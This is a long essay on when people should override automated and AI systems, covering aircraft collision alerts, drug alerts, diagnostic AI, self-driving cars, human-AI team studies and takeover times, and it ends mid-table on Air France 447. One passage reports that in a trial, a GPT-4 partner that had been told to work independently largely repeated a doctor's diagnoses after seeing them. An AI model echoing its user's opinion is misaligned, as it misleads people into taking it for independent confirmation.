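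It did not count seeing the other aircraft as a valid reason. IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, warns in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* that the aircraft the crew sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory. Even if it is, it may change course. Eurocontrol describes an incident in which a crew on approach kept descending because they could see the other aircraft, which then turned and descended towards them.

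Many of these pilots probably avoided the other aircraft without difficulty, so their overrides did no harm. But they gave up the coordination between the two aircraft, which is the system's main advantage over a pilot's eyes.

### An autopilot that flies the advisory

One remedy is to have the aircraft follow the advisory automatically. Airbus offers an autopilot mode that does this, aiming for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the range that the system requires. The pilot monitors the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot at any time. The pilot therefore keeps final authority but no longer has to act for the advisory to take effect.

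Eurocontrol identified this mode as the only measure available to crews that could limit the harm when pilots don't follow advisories correctly. IFATCA advises pilots whose aircraft have the mode to keep the autopilot connected and watch it closely.

Pilots seem willing to leave the autopilot on during TCAS advisories. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews did so in 91% of advisories in an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s. This figure comes from the manufacturer and shows that pilots accept the AP/FD TCAS mode, not how much further apart the aircraft passed. The reference article *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* reports that in September 2021, only about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft were flying with the mode enabled.

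Experimental evidence is more mixed. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that automatic responses made full compliance more common but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, where an aircraft must climb through the other's altitude. A training programme also helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Pilots fully complied in 68% of the runs but complied for an average of 96.6% of each advisory's duration, which again suggests that the result depends heavily on how compliance is defined.

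### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

Doctors see far more warnings than pilots do. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug, or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can usually dismiss the warning with a click and a brief reason.

In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 medication alerts. Doctors overrode 52.6% of them, close to the "roughly half" that Curtis Langlotz mentioned. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% of them appropriate. If the sample was representative, doctors wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all the alerts.

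Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney-related alerts at almost the same rate, 77.4% and 78.0%, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. Allergy records often list a mild side effect, or a drug that the patient has since taken safely, so doctors have good reason to dismiss many of these alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would see no difference between the two kinds of alert, but it should probably remove many of the allergy alerts and find out why doctors ignore the kidney alerts.

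In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong and colleagues (2018) tracked what happened to patients after overrides. They judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug injuries followed 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were less than a fifth of the total but preceded more than half of these injuries.

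These studies depend on reviewers' opinions of what the doctor should have done, and an injury after an override isn't always caused by it. But unlike the radar study, they separate good overrides from bad ones.

The usual explanation for bad overrides is alert fatigue. A doctor who dismisses dozens of pointless warnings in a shift starts to dismiss them by habit, including the occasional important one. Alert fatigue can't explain bad overrides by pilots, who may go years without an advisory. Their mistakes are more likely to come from lack of practice, so fewer alerts would help doctors more than pilots.

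### Doctors who reject AI advice

A drug alert usually applies a fixed rule that the doctor often already knows. Advice from a diagnostic AI is harder to judge. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, chest X-rays with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Each piece of advice came with an explanation that either marked the relevant part of the image or showed similar images from earlier cases.

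| Explanation | Physicians correct when the advice was right | Physicians correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marked area of the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar earlier cases | 85.3% | 26.1% |

When physicians saw marked images, they wrongly overrode about 7% of the software's correct advice and corrected about 24% of its incorrect advice. If all errors are equally bad, overrides at these rates reduce total errors only when the software is wrong more than about 23% of the time. When physicians saw similar cases instead of marks, the threshold was about 36%.

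Doctors did much better in an intensive-care simulation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor et al., 2025), 38 doctors received treatment recommendations from an AI system, some of which were deliberately unsafe. Most of the doctors promptly rejected the unsafe ones, and many asked for a senior colleague's help. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they also paid more attention to the unsafe recommendations. But a few accepted unsafe advice after an experimenter playing a nurse encouraged them to.

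The difference probably lies in what the doctors had to recognise. An intensive-care specialist can see that a dose is dangerous without knowing the ideal one, but a physician rejecting a wrong X-ray reading has to see something in the image that the software missed or misread. People are therefore likely to be better at stopping extreme errors than at correcting plausible ones. This is a reason to give them a veto over dangerous actions, even where they add little to ordinary diagnosis.

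### Algorithm aversion

Some overrides have little to do with the case at hand. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's judgement in favour of a person's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who named it in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well business students would do from their applications, and let them stake their bonus on either their own forecasts or a statistical model's.

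People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it had outperformed them, because they had seen it make mistakes. They forgave similar mistakes more readily in a person. Nina Kottler described radiologists reacting similarly to a silly false alarm.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by the same three researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. Giving people a limited ability to override a system may therefore be worthwhile even if they use it badly, because they might otherwise refuse to use the system at all.

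An early experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) supports the JAMA essay's point that experts are especially prone to algorithm aversion. The researchers gave people a simple rule for predicting which baseball players had won an award. Those who knew more about baseball used the rule less and did worse as a result, but were more confident in their answers.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people often relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. They also discounted advice from other people, so their problem looks more like overconfidence than a particular dislike of algorithms.

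Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians advice on chest X-rays. Human experts had written all of it, but some was labelled as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, while physicians with less experience of reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever its label. Experts may therefore say they trust AI advice less and still follow it when it is wrong.

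There is fairly good evidence that experts take less advice from algorithms, but that doesn't mean their overrides are worse than other people's. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors and were just as accurate when the suggestion was right. Reluctance to take advice does harm mainly when the machine is clearly better than the expert.

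### A full press on the accelerator

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 miles per hour, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was on. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he had engaged the system but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

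The conclusion in AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) is natural but provisional, because the NTSB has not yet determined the cause, according to the local news site Covering Katy. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports that he never applied the brake and that he says he passed out.

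If he did pass out, the car treated pressure from an unconscious man's foot as an instruction. The pedal data can't show whether he was unconscious, confused the accelerator with the brake, or meant to speed up. A log that records this as an override therefore can't be used to assess his judgement, and he may not have exercised any. The findings also don't establish what the software would have done if he hadn't pressed the pedal.

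The case raises the question of whether a car should act on such an input. The F-16's ground-collision system ignores some of the pilot's commands during a recovery, and some cars already cut power when a driver floors the accelerator towards a nearby obstacle at parking speed. A limit at higher speeds is harder to justify, because a driver may need full power to avoid another vehicle. But drivers have few good reasons to reach 70 miles per hour on a residential street, so it is reasonable to design a car to resist the input if it can recognise that kind of street.

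### A crew that chose not to intervene

On 20 December 2025, two pilots in Colorado left an automated system in control of their plane. They were flying a Beechcraft King Air turboprop from Aspen to an airport near Denver, with no passengers, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. They put on their oxygen masks, and Garmin's Emergency Autoland then activated automatically. The system is designed for when the pilot can no longer fly. It selects an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands the aircraft and stops it on the runway. On this flight it reported pilot incapacitation by radio, although both pilots were conscious.

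The pilots could have switched Autoland off. Chris Townsley, chief executive of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said they were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They left the system on and monitored it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Townsley also said they couldn't take back one task and leave the rest to the system. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport. Garmin said it was the first time Autoland had handled a real emergency from start to finish.

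The pilots' decision not to intervene looks sound regardless of how it turned out. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without the person noticing, so a crew that feels fit to fly can be mistaken. The decision was also a use of their final authority, which they kept throughout. But the landing doesn't show that the machine flew better than the pilots would have. They might well have landed safely by hand, and one success is little evidence of how often the system would fail.

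### Overrides that worked

Some overrides have clearly saved an aircraft. A Lion Air crew saved theirs by disabling MCAS the day before the first 737 MAX crash. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in the same position during the climb out of Bilbao. The flight computers used the two matching readings, treated the aircraft as close to a stall and pushed the nose down. It lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off by holding the sidestick back. After consulting engineers on the ground, they disabled the stall protection by switching off one of the units that supplied air data, and landed safely in Munich.

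Investigators examined that flight because the aircraft had plunged thousands of feet. There is usually nothing to investigate when a pilot notices the autopilot drifting and disconnects it after two seconds, a driver brakes before the software would have, or a radiologist rejects a false alarm and sends a healthy woman home.

Suppose drivers override a system 1,000 times, preventing 30 crashes and causing ten. The accident record will include the ten crashes but not the 30 that were prevented. It will also omit the many overrides that made no difference, including wrong ones that happened to do no harm. Anyone judging the drivers by that record would conclude that they should have left the system alone.

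A machine's successful interventions are easier to count than a person's when the machine keeps a log. The US Air Force can count the pilots saved by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) because the aircraft records when the system took the controls and how close the ground was. Hardly anyone keeps a similar count of the times a person stepped in and prevented an accident that a machine would have caused.

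Developers of self-driving cars can estimate whether a safety driver was right to take over from a test vehicle by simulating what the software and the surrounding traffic would have done next. Schwall and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, used this method on 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, most of it with a safety driver. They counted 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, and another 29 that occurred only in simulations where the driver did not take over. The simulated contacts would not appear in an ordinary accident record, and they depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

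## Do human and machine together beat either alone?

Counting good and bad overrides shows what a person adds to a machine or takes away from it, but a hospital choosing between a doctor, a program, and a doctor with a program needs to know which makes the fewest mistakes. In experiments, a person with a machine usually does better than the person alone. But when the machine is better than the person, the pair usually does worse than the machine alone.

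### Better than the doctor, worse than the program

*Complementarity* means that human and machine together do better than either alone. A study that only compares doctors with and without a program can't test for this, because it doesn't measure the program alone. It can only test the weaker claim that doctors do better with the program than without it.

Suppose a doctor and a program each judge whether 100 X-rays show a fracture. Alone, the doctor is right on 70 and the program on 85. The doctor then sees the program's answers and makes the final decision. All the numbers are invented:

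| | X-rays | Doctor's final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both were right | 62 | 62 |
| Only the program was right | 23 | 16 |
| Only the doctor was right | 8 | 4 |
| Both were wrong | 7 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **82** |

With the program's help, the doctor gets 82 right, 12 more than without it. In a trial comparing doctors with and without the program, this would count as a success. But the program would have got 85 right by itself. The doctor corrected four of its mistakes and changed seven of its correct answers to wrong ones.

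A doctor who always knew which answer to believe would get 93 right, failing only on the seven X-rays that the doctor and the program both misread. The pair can therefore beat the program alone only if they make different mistakes and the doctor usually picks the right answer when they disagree.

In the NASA experiment, Skitka's aided students beat the unaided ones but came out only about level with the aid itself.

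### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of the question. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 results, on tasks from diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

The researchers combined results from such different tasks using Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that one average is 2.3 points lower than the other.

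| Human and AI together, compared with | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The human alone, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In more than 95% of the systems in the review, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The review is therefore close to a direct test of giving humans the final say. On average, people used that authority well only on tasks they already did better than the AI.

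In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right about the reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help. For birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine.

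That may be true, but these figures can be explained without it. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points on hotel reviews and by nine on birds. The people judging hotel reviews gained more but still did worse than the AI alone, because they started 18 points behind it. People who make the final decision tend to start from their own answer and move towards the machine's, so those who start far behind have to improve a lot before the pair can beat the machine alone.

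The type of task mattered too. When people chose between set options, the human and machine together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19, though that gain could be due to chance. Disputes over the final say are nearly always about the first kind of task. Explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence made no significant difference on average.

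The review has much less evidence on dividing the work in advance, as a deferral rule does. Only three of the experiments gave separate parts of a task to the human and the AI beforehand. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87, which is too wide to show whether this works better.

Results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or paid online volunteers rather than professionals. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the human-machine pair, because the researchers identified the better of human or machine alone after seeing both scores, while a hospital has to choose before it knows how each will perform on its own patients.

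### Learning when to trust the machine

People can learn when to trust a machine only if they find out whether its judgment or their own was correct. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the review. A typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without being told the correct answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this feedback.

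With feedback, human and machine together scored on average 0.12 above the better of the two alone, and without it 0.17 below, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers. Pairs with both feedback and explanations scored 0.30 above, which could still be chance, while those with explanations but no feedback scored 0.31 below, a clear loss.

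This makes sense, because people can see from an explanation what the AI relied on and learn from feedback whether it was worth relying on. This may partly explain why heatmaps did so little for the radiographers described earlier, who saw only three examinations each. But no experiment in the review compared people with and without feedback on the same task, so the studies that gave feedback may have had better results for some other reason.

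Berger and colleagues also examined three studies that recorded every case. People gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, if they had useful signals to learn from. Following a better AI brings the human-AI pair up to the AI's level, but to do better than the AI, people also have to learn where it fails.

Doctors have difficulty learning when to trust the software they use. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may not hear about a missed cancer until two years later, if ever, and by then the hospital may have updated the software.

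### Doctors and language models

Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved the clinicians' performance, but the pair outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when clinician and AI worked one after the other.

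This seems to contradict the advice to let people decide first. But people who decide first also follow the AI less when it is right. If the AI is more accurate than they are, that can lower their score, even though they accept fewer of its errors. So the better order may depend on how good the AI is.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of who goes first, the doctor or the model, with 70 American physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. They customised GPT-4 as a partner. The doctor and the model each analysed a written case, and the model then set out where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and the others gave theirs first and could then revise it.

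Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources such as medical reference sites and Google. They averaged 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone averaged 87%, and the 90% reported in the abstract appears to be its median score. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, as could the AI's lead over the doctors it helped. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second, a statistically significant difference.

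The 75% is what the doctors scored on their first answers, before they saw the AI's opinion, so part of their improvement may come from looking at the case a second time. The AI's score is based on only 30 responses to six cases.

A supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists three earlier studies, by Goh and colleagues (2024 and 2025) and McDuff and colleagues (2025), that also measured doctors, a language model and the two together:

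| Study and task | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024, diagnostic reasoning | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh 2025, managing patients' care | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff 2025, correct diagnosis among the top ten | Google's PaLM 2, adapted for medicine | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnostic reasoning | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

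In all four studies, doctors with AI scored higher than doctors alone and lower than the AI alone, although in two of them the gap with the AI alone was small. The first and last studies used the same cases and scoring, and the AI performed about as well in both. Everett and colleagues therefore credit the larger gain in their trial to the way they designed the collaboration. That is plausible, but their doctors also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier study.

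Doctors often fail to take good advice from AI and sometimes take bad advice. In the trial, seeing the AI's second opinion raised doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports another experiment, in which doctors who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it only 35% to 47% of the time after seeing the AI's advice.

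The evidence is still limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only ten peer-reviewed ones that qualified. In the two that measured combined scores for diagnosis and management, language models raised the scores by about five points. But in a new setting, the researchers would expect anything from 32 points worse to 41 points better. They also found that doctors with AI didn't always outperform AI alone.

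The models are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google announced PaLM 2 two months later. According to the supplement, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 89% on managing patients' care in a later study. GPT-4 had scored 43.7%, and doctors scored about 35% in both studies. Several generations of stronger models had followed o1 by late 2026, but no published study seems to have tested the newest ones in the same three-way comparison.

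If the pattern in the 106 experiments holds, newer models will help doctors more, but the doctor and AI together will perform even worse relative to the AI alone. That would support the JAMA essay's premise that an AI better than the doctor is also better than the two together. But the pattern comes almost entirely from setups in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides, which is only one way to combine them.

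### Pooling answers without a veto

Another method is to collect answers from people and machines without showing them each other's, then combine the answers by a fixed rule. Nobody can overrule the result. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on each other's cases. They had 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians and put the same cases to five language models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large.

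Each doctor or model could give a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A first choice earned one point, a second choice half a point, a third choice a third of a point, and so on. The researchers gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate on other cases. They also matched different names for the same disease, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" counted as one diagnosis.

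Suppose a patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and all sources carry equal weight:

| | First choice (1 point) | Second choice (½ point) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism |
| Model A | Heart failure | Pulmonary embolism |
| Model B | Asthma | Pulmonary embolism |

The embolism gets 1.5 points and every other diagnosis gets one, so the group reaches the right answer although none of its members ranked it first. The method works because there are more wrong answers than right ones, so mistakes are spread over many diagnoses while points for the correct one add up.

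Groups combining physicians and models did best. Four of the five models beat the average physician, and all five pooled beat 85% of physicians. Yet adding a single physician's answers improved every model, and even the weakest model, which did worse than the average physician, generally improved physicians' results slightly. This complementarity did not depend on the physician knowing when the model was wrong.

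The reason is that doctors and models made different errors. The best model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five in 34% of cases, but an individual doctor had listed it in about 30% of those. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to name the same wrong diagnosis than two models were. A doctor therefore adds more new information to a model's answer than the doctor's accuracy alone would suggest.

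Physicians' and models' errors were still far from independent. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases and the best model missed it in 34%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed it in about 17% of cases (0.34 × 0.49). The figures from Zöller and colleagues imply that both missed it in about 24%, since some cases are hard for physicians and models alike.

The researchers think their results are probably an upper limit on the benefit in practice. Editors had chosen the cases partly for their teaching value, which may have excluded many routine cases that doctors get right. The cases were also text only. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* cautions that a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee the best treatment.

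Pooling also becomes less useful once the members influence each other. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's diagnoses with the doctor's in a sample of 58 cases from their trial. When the AI answered first, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases. When it answered after seeing the doctor's list, it included all three in 48%, although the researchers had told it to work independently. The AI's agreement was therefore partly a repetition of the doctor's own opinion, which makes it weaker confirmation than an independent diagnosis would be.

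In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue that hospitals should measure how much their doctors' errors overlap with an AI system's before adopting it. They cite a classic software experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together much more often than would be expected by chance. Of two AI models that are both 90% accurate, one may make the same errors as the doctors while the other catches what the doctors miss.

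In a worked example, a hospital checks 1,000 cases. Only the doctor is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. The doctor's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, roughly half the 15 in the example.

Amoei and colleagues would send disagreements to a second doctor who has not seen either answer. If the first doctor and the model always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, they disagree on 140 cases in this example. Always siding with the model would settle 80 of these correctly, so the arrangement beats the model alone only if the second doctor gets more than 57% of them right. That may be harder than it sounds, because a doctor and a good model have already disagreed on these cases.

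Shared errors are rare, so the hospital would need to audit many cases, each with an expert-checked answer. With the error rates in the example and the strict limit that Amoei and colleagues suggest, even a doctor and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Few hospitals could check that many cases, let alone repeat the audit after each software update.

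Pooling gives final authority to a formula. That is easy to accept when the formula only lists diagnoses for a doctor to consider, but the doctor can then override the list, so the same problems arise as with any other advice. Zöller and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether showing doctors the pooled answer improves their final diagnosis.

### From test scores to patients

Nearly all these results are scores on written cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published over more than ten years and found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes.

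In a newer test using real records, researchers gave o1 the notes available when 76 patients arrived at a Boston emergency department. The model reached the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for a physician. But David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, argued in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that reaching a tricky final diagnosis isn't necessarily what matters in real medicine, where outcomes are more subtle and varied. The study also tested the model alone, so we can't tell from it whether doctors would do better with the model's help.

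The best test on actual patients so far comes from Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checked the officer's notes during the visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. The officer could accept, modify or ignore the advice.

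The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits found that officers with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis, a suitable treatment plan and a complete note. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients seen by officers with the tool, compared with 2.0% of patients seen by the other officers. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance.

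This does not prove that the tool made no difference. The researchers' estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, with a central estimate of five fewer. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest, but with only about 20 failures per 1,000 to begin with, even five fewer would be worth having from a tool that cost about four US cents per patient. The clinics already audited their care regularly, which left less room for improvement.

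An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians using a very similar tool. Njeri, a clinical officer, told WNYC in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that she would have sent one sick child home without the tool's prompt. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

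How officers used their final say may partly explain why outcomes didn't change even though notes improved. Experts examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated about 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28.4%. An officer may know things about a patient that are missing from the notes, but some good advice probably never reached the patient.

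In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji sees the Kenyan result, in which the process improved but the outcome did not, as a reason to doubt the JAMA essay. He argues that health care has spent decades learning that better scores on measurable processes do not necessarily mean better care. Hospitals have adopted some quality measures with little evidence that they help patients, and such measures often overlook trust, communication and unintended harm. Many studies that favour AI measure processes of this kind, such as listing diagnoses or following guidelines.

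The general warning is sound, and it applies equally to studies that favour doctors or doctor-AI teams. The Kenyan trial is less useful as an argument against autonomous AI, because it tested AI as an adviser. A supporter of the essay could say that the officers' reluctance to follow good advice is why the AI should act alone. A defender of human authority could reply that the officers may have protected patients from the roughly 4% of alerts that the experts considered unsafe or inappropriate. The trial doesn't show who is right, because no patients received care from the AI alone.

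No trial published by late 2026 appears to have compared patient outcomes for doctors alone, AI alone and the two together. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which took part in the Kenyan study, describes the study as one of the first randomised trials to test generative AI on patient outcomes. MASAI followed patients but had no group that relied on software alone.

Such a trial would also have to be very large. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, even with only two groups. A trial on a narrower condition with frequent, measurable outcomes would need far fewer. Adjusting insulin for diabetes is one candidate, since blood sugar shows within weeks whether the dose was right.

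## Can people still take over after long reliance on automation?

The experiments on human–machine teams mostly lasted hours or weeks, but pilots, drivers and doctors may use the same automation for years. During that time the machine does most of the ordinary work, and people step in mainly when it can't handle a situation. If they can no longer do the job themselves, giving them the final say achieves little.

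The classic argument for doubting that they can comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Designers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can.
2. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.
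3. To take over, a person needs practised hands, knowledge of how the process behaves, and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.
4. Someone who only watches gradually loses the first two and never fully builds the third.
5. Something is usually wrong when the operator has to take over, so the job then demands more skill than normal operation does.
6. The better the automation works, the less practice the operator gets, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

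An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge thought that an expert who had spent a long time monitoring might perform like a novice. She also reported a concern that automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

"Ironies of Automation" covers two problems that need different remedies. The first is that a skilled operator may not be ready to take over at a given moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency allows no such preparation. An earlier warning helps with this problem. It can't help with the second, which is that operators lose the skill itself over months or years.

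### Seconds to take back a car

A Level 3 car can prompt its fallback user, who may be watching a film, to resume driving. Researchers call the delay before the driver steers or brakes the "takeover time" and the time the car allows the "time budget".

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report that these averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 33 metres every second:

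| | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest average | 0.69 seconds | 23 metres |
| Mean of all the averages | 2.72 seconds | 91 metres |
| Least time a fully distracted driver needs, according to a 2015 review | 7 seconds | 233 metres |
| Time budget that a 2017 review considered adequate | 10 seconds | 333 metres |
| Longest average | 19.79 seconds | 660 metres |

The longest average comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. An earlier review found that drivers with three seconds to respond took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and those with seven seconds took 3.04 seconds. Takeover times therefore partly reflect how quickly drivers think they need to act, as well as how quickly they can.

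Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were slower to take over if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, and faster if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than average, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Suppose a fleet of cars makes 100,000 takeover requests a day and allows ten seconds for each. If one driver in 200 needs longer, 500 takeovers a day will come too late.

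Drivers who respond quickly don't necessarily drive well afterwards. Liang and colleagues report that drivers given little time to take over do so quickly but drive poorly, partly because they overreact. In a simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off, long enough to travel more than a kilometre at 120 km/h. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) concludes that a driver's mental load and spare capacity affect the quality of a takeover more than awareness of the surroundings alone.

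*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real vehicles asked the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane. More time would clearly help there, but Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may dismiss a request that comes too early as a false alarm. They suggest adjusting the lead time to each driver and situation.

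An automated car can slow down and stop if nobody responds to a request to take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but pointed out that an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable instead.

### Four minutes over the Atlantic

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro towards Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the Airbus A330 lost its autopilot and its usual stall protection.

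| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
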